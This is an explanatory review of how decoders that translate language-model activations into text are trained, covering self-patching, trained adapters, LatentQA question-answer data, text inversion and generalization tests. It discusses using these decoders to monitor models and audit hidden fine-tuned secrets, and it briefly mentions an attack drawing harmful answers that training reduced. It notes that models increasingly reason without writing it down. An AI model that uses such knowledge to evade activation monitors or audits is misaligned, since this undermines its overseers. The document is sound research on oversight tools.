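# Sources of Supervision for Training Decoders That Translate Activations into Text

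## What an activation decoder is and why its training labels are hard to obtain

An activation decoder is a language model that takes the internal state of another language model, the target model, as input and describes that state in words or answers questions about it. The internal state consists of vectors, long lists of numbers that the target model computes while it processes text. A person can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them. With a working decoder, a researcher could ask in plain English what the target model represents at a given point in a text, such as the user's occupation or a plan for the end of a line of verse. Different research groups call the decoder a verbalizer, an explainer or an oracle.

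Developers monitor language models mostly by reading what the models write, including the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

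### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier token positions to the current one, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

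Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the rule for layer ℓ, which without the normalisation steps comes to:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The running sum h is the residual stream. An activation here means the value of h at one layer and one token position. This value is a vector, with a few thousand entries in the models that most of this research uses.

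Each layer adds its output to the activation instead of overwriting it, so the token's embedding remains one term of the sum at every depth. Attention also adds information from earlier tokens. An activation from the middle of the network therefore mixes the text the model received with whatever the model has computed about it. This mixture causes much of the difficulty in training decoders.

Researchers choose which layer to take activations from by experiment. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) used layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a search over settings, and they explain the choice by saying that middle layers carry the richest meaning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got better results with Qwen3-8B at layer 22, about 62% of the way through the network, than at layer 18, and better results still when they used five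 adjacent layers together.

### How a vector takes the place of a word

After a transformer looks up the embeddings of its input tokens, it works only with vectors, so it can take in a vector from elsewhere at a token's position without any new components. Researchers write a prompt that contains a placeholder token and insert the activation at that position, a step called injection. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a question mark as the placeholder. A prompt about two activations contains the number of the layer they came from, two question marks, and then an ordinary question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. The decoder processes all of this as one prompt, with the activations inserted at the two question marks.

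This works only if the decoder can interpret the vectors, so the decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the copy is fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. During training, Karvonen and colleagues switch off the added weights to produce the activations, so the same network serves as both target model and decoder.

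Decoding activations from a different model family is much harder. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder built from the model Ministral on activations from Llama 3. It scored 0.00 when asked for a country's currency, while a decoder built from Llama 3 scored 0.79. The Ministral decoder scored no higher than 0.20 on any of the six kinds of fact they tested.

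One of the two common rules for injection is replacement, in which the researcher replaces the vector at the placeholder with the activation v, sometimes after multiplying v by a constant. Pan and colleagues do this at layer 0 of the decoder, so that as many layers as possible remain to process the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embedding of the placeholder with a scaled activation.

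Under norm-matched addition, the rule that Karvonen and colleagues use after the decoder's second layer, the placeholder keeps its own vector h and the activation comes on top:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of h, its geometric length. Take h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10). The norm of h is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the norm of v is 10. Dividing v by its norm gives (0, 1), which has length 1 and points the same way. Multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives h′ = (3, 9).

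The length of v does not affect the result, so a v of (0, 1) or (0, 1000) would also have given (3, 9). This means nobody has to calibrate each source when the vectors come from different layers or procedures and vary widely in size. However, the decoder cannot use any information that the length carried.

Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition because replacement caused problems in training. The norms at the placeholder positions grew 20-fold by the injection point with replacement after the first layer, and 100,000-fold with replacement after the second. Bauer and colleagues also got clearly worse results on Qwen3-8B whenever they replaced the embedding, though they ran no formal comparison. Replacement can still work, though. Karvonen and colleagues used it for their decoder on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues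 based their whole method on it.

The strength of the injection also matters. Bauer and colleagues doubled the added term, which in the example would give (3, 14). Overall performance barely changed, but the score on their hallucination test, where higher is better, rose from 79% to 85%. They guess that language models rarely draw the whole content of an answer from a single token, and that a stronger injection helps overcome this tendency.

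### The training loss

Most trained decoders share one objective. For an activation v, a question q and a target answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises the cross-entropy

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | v, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to each correct token, given the activation, the question and the part of the answer that precedes it. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the target model has an instruction to imagine being a pirate and then receives a question about the color of the sky. The decoder gets activations from this prompt along with the question of how the assistant will speak, and the target answer is "Like a pirate". If the decoder assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 (and each word is one token), the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. It falls to zero as the three probabilities approach 1.

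This formula has no term for what v encodes, so training pushes the decoder towards a target answer just as hard when that answer is false of the activation as when it is true. The loss also falls just as far if the decoder works out the answer from the wording of the question instead of from v. Whether the decoder learns to read v therefore depends on where the target answers come from.

### Why nobody can write the labels directly

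Pan and colleagues modelled their task on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. Pictures are easy to label. One annotator can look at a photograph and write that a dog is asleep on a sofa, and a second can check the description. Activations are hard to label because no annotator can look at a few thousand numbers from layer 15 and write down what they mean, which is largely why decoders are needed.

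Pan and colleagues name collecting a dataset that maps activations to descriptions as a key difficulty, and Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, calls the lack of such data the main problem to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that supervised decoders can train only on cases where researchers can obtain the truth, and that these cases are narrow. For the questions that matter most to safety, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, they point out that there is no truth to check against because the belief is unobservable.

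Every label is therefore a stand-in. The researcher knows something about the circumstances that produced the activation, and assumes that the activation encodes it. The main sources of supervision differ in which circumstances they use:

- Self-patching does without labels: an untrained copy of the target model receives the activation and continues a prompt designed to draw out a description.
- Synthetic question-answer pairs ask about the input context, typically an instruction that the target model received and the decoder did not see.
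- Known interventions supply the answer through a change that the researcher makes, either as the measured effect of the change on the target model or as its content, such as a secret word trained into the weights.
- Context prediction and activation reconstruction need no question-answer labels, because the target is the neighbouring text or the activation itself.

A stand-in label can fail in two ways, and the first is by describing something the activation does not contain. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the answers to many questions in the LatentQA dataset are hard to retrieve from the activations supplied, so the decoder can lower its loss on them only by guessing. It may then keep guessing after training. A decoder that confidently makes up details about a model's reasoning is worse than no decoder, at least for an auditor who believes them.

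The other failure is a label that is true but too easy to produce. Pan and colleagues encountered this problem early. When they gave the decoder activations from the tokens of the pirate instruction itself, it could read the embedding of "pirate", which is still a term in the residual stream, and repeat the word. In part of the training data, they therefore withheld those activations and supplied only activations from the user's question that followed, to which attention had carried traces of the instruction.

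### Text inversion

The pirate shortcut is a simple case of a wider problem that researchers call text inversion, in which the decoder recovers the input text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target model has learned in training that a person named Alice comes from Peru, and it processes a sentence that mentions her. The decoder receives the activation, is asked which country Alice comes from, and answers "Peru". It may have found the country in the activation, where the target model had retrieved it. Or it may have found only the name "Alice" and supplied "Peru" from its own memory, since the decoder is a copy of the target model and learned the same facts.

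Both routes give the same correct answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but only the first gives the researcher information about the target model. Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what can be learned from a model's internal state but not from its input text or by prompting it. A decoder that works by text inversion provides none. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* treats the two ingredients as related but separate confounds. A decoder can paraphrase text that it has decoded from near the activation, and it can answer from its own knowledge.

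Text inversion can be a legitimate design choice, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) builds a system around it. One model reconstructs a text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers the question from the reconstructed text alone. The paper criticizes the usual design, in which a single model both extracts the information and answers, because nobody can see which step produced an error. Separating the steps lets people inspect the intermediate text. If a decoder performs the same two steps internally, a user who takes its answer for a report on the target model's reasoning is mistaken about what the tool does. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this could be happening with several popular methods and tests.

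### Four kinds of generalization

A decoder is useful only on activations that have no labels, so its accuracy on training examples matters little. Saying that a decoder "generalizes" can mean at least four different things, and papers do not always distinguish them.

The mildest form of generalization is to new items of a trained question type, such as judging whether a film review is positive when that review was not seen in training. Generalizing to new question types is more demanding, such as identifying a text's language when no training question concerned language. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports both for an Activation Oracle, a decoder trained on a varied mixture of tasks, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The oracle scored between 80% and 99% on the tasks in its training mixture. On tasks held out from training, where chance is 50%,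 it scored 92.5% for identifying a language, 85.3% for the topic of a news item and 84.1% for singular against plural. These are good results, but a decoder could achieve them by text inversion because all three properties are plain from the input text.

New kinds of vector pose a different challenge. A researcher who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a model can run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other. The result is a vector that neither model produced. Karvonen and colleagues give such differences to a decoder trained only on ordinary activations. Norm-matched addition removes the size of the difference, so (0, 0.1) enters the decoder exactly as (0, 10) did in the example above. The decoder therefore cannot tell from the input whether fine-tuning changed a great deal or almost nothing.

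The last kind concerns activations from a model altered after the decoder was trained. An auditor would like to train one decoder on a public model and use it on any fine-tuned version of that model, including one whose developer has hidden something. Karvonen and colleagues test this with copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The decoder was trained only on the original Gemma. The secret word does not appear in the prompt, so recovering the prompt is not enough to find it.

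Tests often combine a new kind of vector with an altered model. The difference between an original model's activations and a fine-tuned model's involves both, so a decoder could score poorly on it for either reason. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can separate these causes. They are directions in activation space, found by a method that splits each activation into a few active components. A feature from the unaltered target model is a new kind of vector for a decoder trained on whole activations, but it involves no change to the model.

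## Patching activations into the model's own forward pass

Self-patching takes the least work of any way around the missing labels, because it needs no training. Two versions appeared in early 2024, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao).

### From an activation to a sentence

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the model represents at the word "States" in a sentence about the United States. Patchscopes takes four steps:

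1. Run the model on the sentence (the source prompt) and save the activation at "States" from some layer.
2. Transform the activation if necessary. The default is to leave it alone.
3. Run the same model on a second text (the target prompt), for example "The largest city in x", as far as a chosen target layer.
4. Overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved activation, let the model run on from there, and read what it writes.

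The second run does not include the source sentence, so any information about that sentence must come through the one vector. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information. If the model outputs "New York City", it may have gotten only the country from the activation and the city from its own weights, so text inversion is possible even without training.

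The target prompt determines what question the model is given, so "The meaning of X is" prompts it for a definition. Chen and colleagues prefer to ask the model to repeat or summarise a message containing only placeholders. In most of their experiments, they used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, put five placeholders in the user's message, overwrote all five at layer 3, and started the model's reply with a promise to summarise.

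The model tends to keep writing after it has run out of things to report. An activation that encodes only Mount Everest may produce a sentence about the mountain's popularity with tourists. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token t of the readout a relevancy score:

score = p(t | prompt, earlier tokens, activation) − p(t | prompt, earlier tokens)

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation in place and 0.01 without it, the word scores 0.59, and the activation is responsible for it. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.68 without it, it scores only 0.02, because the word already follows naturally from "popular tourist".

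### Why an untrained model can read the vector

Chen and colleagues suggest that the residual stream gives all layers a shared representation, so a vector from a late layer is still meaningful in an early one.

The match is far from perfect, though. Early layers normally receive vectors close to word embeddings, while a vector from the middle of the network has a different length and contains much more than the word. The model did not receive such vectors at early layers during training, so it may not treat them as words with meanings.

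### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each text describes a series of actions that leaves an object in one of two states. They took the activation at the last mention of the object and asked the model to choose between the true state and the false one. On 3,400 test items, the model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher for later source layers. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

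Smaller models scored lower, mainly because they more often failed to follow the instruction. The 7B model named neither option in 27% of its replies, compared with 4% for the 70B model, and once Chen and colleagues dropped those replies, the models scored about the same. A poor readout can therefore reflect poor instruction-following rather than missing information in the activation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early in a model's layers its next word can be predicted. Their target prompt showed a few random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, to make the model more likely to output the patched token. From layer 10 upwards, in four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method predicted the model's eventual next word better than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to the activation, while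 the tuned lens applies a trained linear map first.

Patching also showed how Vicuna 13B resolves a name over its early layers. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the readout from layers 1 and 2 described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 6 it named Diana and included her dates. A probe could have revealed these intermediate answers only if someone had thought of them in advance.

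The main comparison with probes used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and twelve kinds of fact that the model could state itself. Self-patching did significantly better than probes on six. It scored 51.0% on a country's currency, compared with 17.7% for probes, and 47.8% on a company's chief executive, compared with 5.0%. Probes did better on the category an object belongs to, scoring 65.6% to self-patching's 54.8%.

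The probes were at a disadvantage because a probe can output only answers that appeared in its training data. Few people run more than one company, so the executive task was close to impossible for a probe. Six of the twelve tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

### An answer at any layer counts

The scoring also favoured self-patching. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an item as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so self-patching got 28 attempts per source activation, while the probe got one. If each attempt had a 5% chance of containing the answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

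Real attempts are not independent, and a model rarely names the right chief executive by luck, so this can't account for the whole result. But 47.8% is the share of cases in which at least one target layer gives the right name, and a user who doesn't already know the name can't tell which layer that is.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an even looser scoring rule for questions that chain two facts, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They moved the activation for the company into the position where the model needed it, and counted an item as correct if any pair of source and target layers worked. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so there are up to 1,600 pairs to try. Self-patching got 50% of 46 questions right, compared with 20% for the unmodified model and 36% when the prompt told the model to think step by step. Each baseline had only one attempt per question,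 and the step-by-step answers were limited to 20 tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and it doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Scale, layer and wording

The length of the injected vector strongly affects the explanation. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied self-patching to SAE features of Gemma 2B, asking the model for the meaning of the word "X". An SAE feature is only a direction, so they had to choose the vector's length. Vectors that were too short led to contradictory explanations, while those that were too long led to generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best length varied by feature.

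Patching in a vector of the wrong length can produce a readout that is fluent but wrong. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) patched in the output of a single MLP at the token "Wales" and got "Tesla, Car Company". After they multiplied the vector by a constant, the readout became a royal title for a woman, which fits the prompt. Only someone who knows the prompt can tell that the first readout is wrong.

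Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the length without knowing the answer by combining two signals, how similar the model's later state is to the injected feature and how uncertain the model is about the first word of its explanation. They then compared their explanations with labels that GPT-3.5 had already written from texts that activate each feature. The explanations agreed with the labels for 54% of features with the three best lengths by this measure, and for 51% with all 32 lengths.

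They also checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. On a lenient reading, the self-patched explanation alone was right in 33 cases and the existing label alone in 9. On a strict reading, the counts were 20 and 21. The strict reading penalised the method's tendency to give a word's meaning when the feature responds to its spelling. For example, one explanation of a feature active on words starting with "Char" was about gifts, apparently because of "charity".

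The injection layer also matters. Chen and colleagues got better results when they injected before layer 20 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, probably because a later injection leaves too few layers to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Patching late also leaves the placeholder in the earlier layers, where the words that follow can still attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates longer descriptions. A reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* noticed a similar problem, in which explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet because the placeholder was an "X". A neutral placeholder and a shorter prompt made the explanations more consistent.

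Even the order of computation can change the results. When Li and colleagues ran Patchscopes on Llama 3, average accuracy was 0.38 in parallel on separate GPUs and 0.49 in sequence. That gap is larger than many of the differences between methods that papers report.

### When the model answers from habit

The untrained model's prior associations also affect its answers. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences that mention an object in an unusual colour, such as purple broccoli. When they patched the activation at "broccoli" into a prompt asking whether the colour of x is green or purple, the models often answered "green".

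To measure the effect, they compared objects that the model strongly associates with one colour with objects that it doesn't. Across four models, the readout gave the stated colour less often for the first group, by 18.84% on average. For those objects, Llama-3-8B named the stated colour only 23% of the time and Qwen3-4B 48%, although the prompt offered just two options.

Gong and colleagues correct for this by asking the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the activation, which shows what the model would say from habit. A model picks each word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. The corrected score is

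(1 + α) × (score with the activation) − α × (score with the word)

Suppose the activation gives green a score of 3 and purple 2, and the plain word gives green 4 and purple 1. With α = 1, green gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and purple gets 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the answer changes to purple. This correction raised the rate for Llama-3-8B from 23% to 56%, so in many of these cases the broccoli activation carried the colour and the untrained readout suppressed it. But the correction needs a word to compare with, and an SAE feature or a difference between two activations doesn't have one.

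### Training a small adapter

Self-patching alone uses no supervision beyond the model's original training on text, so the model has not been trained to describe activations accurately. Researchers can add supervision while keeping the model frozen by training a small function, called an adapter, that transforms the activation before it is patched in.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, tried adapters of several sizes. The simplest useful one is

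f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a fixed vector, the bias, which is the same for every activation. For Llama-3.1-8B this amounts to 4,097 trained numbers. The largest adapter multiplies h by a full matrix and has 16.8 million.

Self-patching provides the decoder in this arrangement, but the training labels come from other language models. Some labels are descriptions of SAE features that another language model wrote from example texts. For the others, Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, subtracted the average activation, and paired each resulting vector with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

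On one set of SAE features, the loss on held-out labels was 4.83 with no adapter. Learning only the scale α reduced it to 4.54, and adding the bias b reduced it to 1.79. The best adapter reached 1.62, so the bias accounts for about 85% of the total improvement. Correcting the scale therefore removes only a small part of the untrained model's error on this measure.

Much of what b supplies is the style of a typical label, which an adapter can learn with only 4,097 parameters. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, it produced capitals whenever they made the activation short enough for b to dominate. Given a vector of zeros, which carries no information, the Wikipedia adapter still answered specifically and confidently with "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

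Scores that don't reward style show that the adapters also read the activation. For SAE features, Pepper and colleagues had a model write short texts to match each description and measured how often the feature became active, which they call the hit rate. On Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter's descriptions reached 69.7%, against 48.1% for untrained self-patching and 50.0% for the labels the adapter was trained on. An adapter can outperform its labels if their errors are mostly random, just as a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points around it.

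The results also support the idea that all layers share a representation. One adapter trained on features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 adapters trained on one layer each. Pepper and colleagues note another possible reason for this: b may work as an all-purpose instruction that has little to do with any particular layer.

Pepper and colleagues also tested the adapter on sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter's readouts contained the unstated name in 91.0% of 500 such questions, against 56.4% for untrained self-patching. But they sampled ten readouts at each of 32 layers and 20 positions, or 6,400 per question, and counted a question as a success if any readout contained the name. Among questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of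 the adapter's readouts contained the name, compared with 0.38% without the adapter. The score also can't rule out text inversion, since a reader that recovers "author of The Republic" can supply "Plato" from its own knowledge.

The main alternative is to fine-tune the decoder itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beats untrained self-patching on SAE features. Pepper and colleagues trained small LoRA decoders on the same data as their adapters and found little difference. The LoRA decoders named the right Wikipedia topic 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the adapters, and had a hit rate of 62.3% on SAE features, compared with 59.2%. So for a single fixed question about meaning, an adapter provides most of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. An adapter trained on one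 question has not learned to answer others, but Pepper and colleagues suggest training on varied questions next.

### Readouts as pseudo-labels

A researcher could also train a decoder to reproduce the untrained model's readouts. The readouts would then be pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a model produces and nobody has checked. This has barely been tried, and no published decoder seems to have been trained this way.

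The broccoli result suggests that a decoder trained on unfiltered readouts would learn to output "green", and more training would only make it do so more consistently. The readouts would need a filter. For SAE features, the hit rate can serve as one, because it tests a description against the feature's behaviour. Pepper and colleagues propose using such scores as a reward in reinforcement learning but have not run the experiment. An ordinary activation has no comparable test, because it occurs once and new text can't switch it on.

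The closest experiment trains the target model rather than a decoder. Chen and colleagues read out activations at layer 15 while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat processed a question about making a Molotov cocktail. The model judged its own readouts, and training penalised the layer whenever they mentioned harmful objects. After eight updates, the share of 388 requests for which an attack drew harmful answers fell from 89% to 4%. The readouts evidently carried a usable signal, but this doesn't show that they are accurate enough to serve as decoder labels, since a label has to be right about a specific activation and a reward only has to be right on average.

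### Can a method trained on no questions overfit?

Self-patching uses no training questions, so its weights can't overfit to them as a trained decoder's can. But the researcher still chooses the prompt, the layers and the length of the vector. Choosing these by looking at the answers fits the method to the test, and the any-layer rule does this separately for every item. The model also has tendencies from its original training, which override the activation much as a shortcut learned from a question set would.

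The lack of training also does not make the method more general. Pepper and colleagues tested each Llama-3.1-8B adapter on kinds of vectors it had not been trained on. They gave every method six attempts per vector, at different lengths. The first two columns show hit rates on two sets of SAE features, and the last column shows the share of Wikipedia topics identified correctly.

| Method | Llama Scope features | Goodfire features | Wikipedia topics |
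|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-patching | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Simple adapter, trained on Wikipedia topics | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full-matrix adapter, trained on Wikipedia topics | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| Simple adapter, trained on Goodfire features | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |

The simple adapters beat the untrained method even on vectors unlike their training data. The full-matrix adapter performs best on its training topics but worse than the untrained method on SAE features, which suggests overfitting. The worry about training is therefore justified mainly for adapters with many parameters.

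Gemma-2-9B-IT is a partial exception. The simple adapter trained on Wikipedia topics had a hit rate of 17.1% on SAE features in this model, compared with 28.5% for untrained self-patching. Even an adapter with a few thousand trained parameters can transfer badly, and whether it does seems to depend on the model.

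## Question-answer pairs about instructions hidden from the decoder

A decoder that can answer many questions must be trained on many questions with known answers, unlike an adapter trained only on descriptions. One easy way to get them is to write questions about part of the target model's input and then withhold that part from the decoder. Pan and colleagues released a dataset built this way in December 2024, revised the paper in March 2026, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They call their decoder a first attempt at training a system for LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations.

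### The recipe

A model asked about the color of the sky replies in its default style, which gives a questioner little to ask about. Pan and colleagues therefore put an instruction, the control, in front of the neutral message. Each training example takes four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes a control, such as the pirate instruction, and expands it into a dialogue with a neutral user message (the question about the sky) and a reply ("It be blue, matey").
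2. o1-preview writes question-answer pairs about the control. Some ask what the control was, and others ask what follows from it. For the pirate, one question is about the model's goal, and the answer is "To sail the Seven Seas".
3. The target model processes the text, and the researchers save its layer 15 activations, in many cases only those from the user's message.
4. The decoder receives these activations and a question, and training raises the probability it gives to the written answer.

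The dataset has 16,732 items. In 4,670 of them the control is a goal, such as using alliteration in the next sentence, and in 3,359 it is a persona. The other 8,703 are extractive items, where the questions are about information that the control gives the target model. Slightly more than half of the data therefore trains the decoder to retrieve information stated in the input text.

### Masking the control

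In early experiments, decoders trained on a simpler version of this dataset often failed to generalize. Pan and colleagues credit three design decisions with fixing this. The most important for label quality is activation masking, their name for withholding the control's own activations.

The task remains possible because of attention. Leaving out normalisation and the division of attention into several heads, attention adds this sum to the activation at position i:

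attention output at i = Σ a(i, j) · W · h(j), over all positions j up to i

Here h(j) is the activation at position j after the previous layer, W is a learned matrix, and the weights a(i, j) add up to 1. When the model processes "sky", "pirate" is one of the earlier positions. If its weight is 0.2, the model multiplies the activation at "pirate" by W and by 0.2, then adds the result to the sum. Every layer repeats this step, so by layer 15 the activation at "sky" can contain information from "pirate" that arrived both directly and through the words in between.

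A masked decoder has to learn to interpret the traces that the hidden instruction leaves in the activations. Masking stops the decoder from copying the instruction, but it doesn't prevent text inversion. Once the decoder can interpret the traces, it could work out that the instruction contained the word "pirate" and answer from that word.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) reduce each activation to 16 active components, which have automatically written descriptions. In one example, a system message mentioned that the user had male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the user then asked about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The components active during the user's question included components for the names "Luis" and "Jeff", although neither name appears in the text. This trace of a male user apparently came from the system message.

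However, the target model does not need to copy the whole control into the message tokens, because it can attend to the control again when it writes its reply. The activations supplied to the decoder may therefore contain little of the answer for some training pairs.

The second design decision is to vary where the activations come from. Some examples use activations from the control, some from the user's message, and some from both the message and the reply, so the decoder learns to handle all three.

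The third is to make the dialogues match their controls more closely, because the target model didn't always follow them. Pan and colleagues used a more emphatic instruction for some of the data and had a more capable model write the dialogues for the rest. The drawback of the second method is that the target model reads replies another model wrote. If a reply is written in a pirate's voice, the label is correct for that text whether or not the target model would have talked like a pirate.

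### Identifying hidden personas

In the main test, Pan and colleagues told the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character and then gave it ordinary requests. They gave the decoder activations from only the user's part of the dialogue and asked it about the persona. GPT-4 matched the decoder's answer to one of 25 names. An easy list mixed fictional characters, scientists and political figures. A hard list contained only scientists, and for these they asked about the assistant's most famous discovery. None of the personas appeared in the decoder's training data.

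The decoder reached 100% on the easy list and 92% on the hard one. SelfIE, the untrained self-patching method, scored 76 points lower on the easy list and 77.3 points lower on the hard one. GPT-4, which read the user's messages and the replies but not the instruction, scored 2.7 points lower on the easy list and 18.7 points lower on the hard one. With 25 names, each name is worth 4 points, so GPT-4's gap on the easy list is smaller than the value of one name.

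The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 had less information. The target model had the persona's name in its context, and attention could carry it into the message tokens. GPT-4 had to infer the name from the style and content of the replies. In one example, the model was playing Claude Shannon and hinted at being a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well. The decoder's answer pointed more clearly to Shannon.

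This shows that the activations still encode the name and that the decoder can retrieve it. It doesn't show that the decoder finds information that isn't in the input, since anyone who could read the instruction would know the answer, and an auditor who can record activations can usually record the prompt too.

The test procedure also helped every method by allowing retries. After a wrong match, Pan and colleagues ran the same method on another dialogue and gave GPT-4 the extra output, using up to five dialogues in total. A real user wouldn't know that the first match was wrong, so they wouldn't know to try again.

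The training data include thousands of other personas, so the result on the easy list shows the mildest kind of generalization, to new items of a trained question type. The question about discoveries on the hard list is somewhat further from the training questions.

### Facts about a named subject

The second test uses question types absent from training. The target model reads a phrase that mentions a subject, such as LeBron James, and the decoder must answer a question about that subject, such as which sport he plays. The table gives accuracy on six kinds of fact.

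| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company behind a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

On average, the decoder beats Patchscopes by 38.2 points and the probes by 32.2. The comparison with Patchscopes is sounder because both methods used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an average over its first 15 layers. Pan and colleagues copied the probe figures from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who measured them on GPT-J, an older and smaller model. The probes still beat the decoder on athletes' positions, where the small set of possible answers suits a classifier.

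The gain over Patchscopes shows that training on personas, goals and extractive items helps a decoder answer unrelated questions. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's language prior, the knowledge of language and the world it gained in its original training. That explanation is also consistent with text inversion. Li and colleagues later matched the relation results with a zero-shot baseline that uses no activations.

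### Larger models and more data

Pan and colleagues also trained decoders for smaller Llama-3 models. On the persona test, the 1B model scored 30% on the easy list and 12% on the hard one. The 3B model scored 96% and 88%, so most of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

The loss on 500 new controls of the three trained types fell as the model grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and as the training set grew from a quarter of the data to half and then all of it.

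The target model and the decoder grew together, so the gain from model size has several possible causes. A larger decoder may interpret activations better, or a larger target model may represent its instructions more clearly. A larger model also has more general knowledge with which to guess a likely answer once it has recognised the control.

### What the label certifies

The label establishes only that the instruction to be a pirate was in the target model's context. Using the instruction to label the activation also assumes that the activations at the positions the decoder reads encode it. If the decoder's answer is meant to predict behaviour, the target model must also act on the instruction. The recipe does not check either assumption for each pair, and the conference abstract by Pan and colleagues describes the dataset as pseudo-labeled.

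Some labels include details that are not even in the instruction. For example, o1-preview inferred the goal of sailing the Seven Seas from the word "pirate", and the target model may not have represented that goal at all. A decoder can get a low loss on such an item by recovering "pirate" and adding what people usually associate with pirates. Training on these pairs therefore rewards adding plausible details, which may contribute to the guessing that Bauer and colleagues complain about. A repaired version of the question set now exists.

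Pan and colleagues accept that their decoder may hallucinate, but they trust it partly because it can steer the target model. They take a question and a desired answer, calculate what change to the activation would make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and adjust the target model's weights to move the activation in that direction.

They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. Before steering, the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.3% of pairs. After steering towards being unbiased, this fell to 60.9%. The figure for a model with no preference would be 50%. With DPO, a standard training method that learns from preferred and rejected examples, it was 61.7%.

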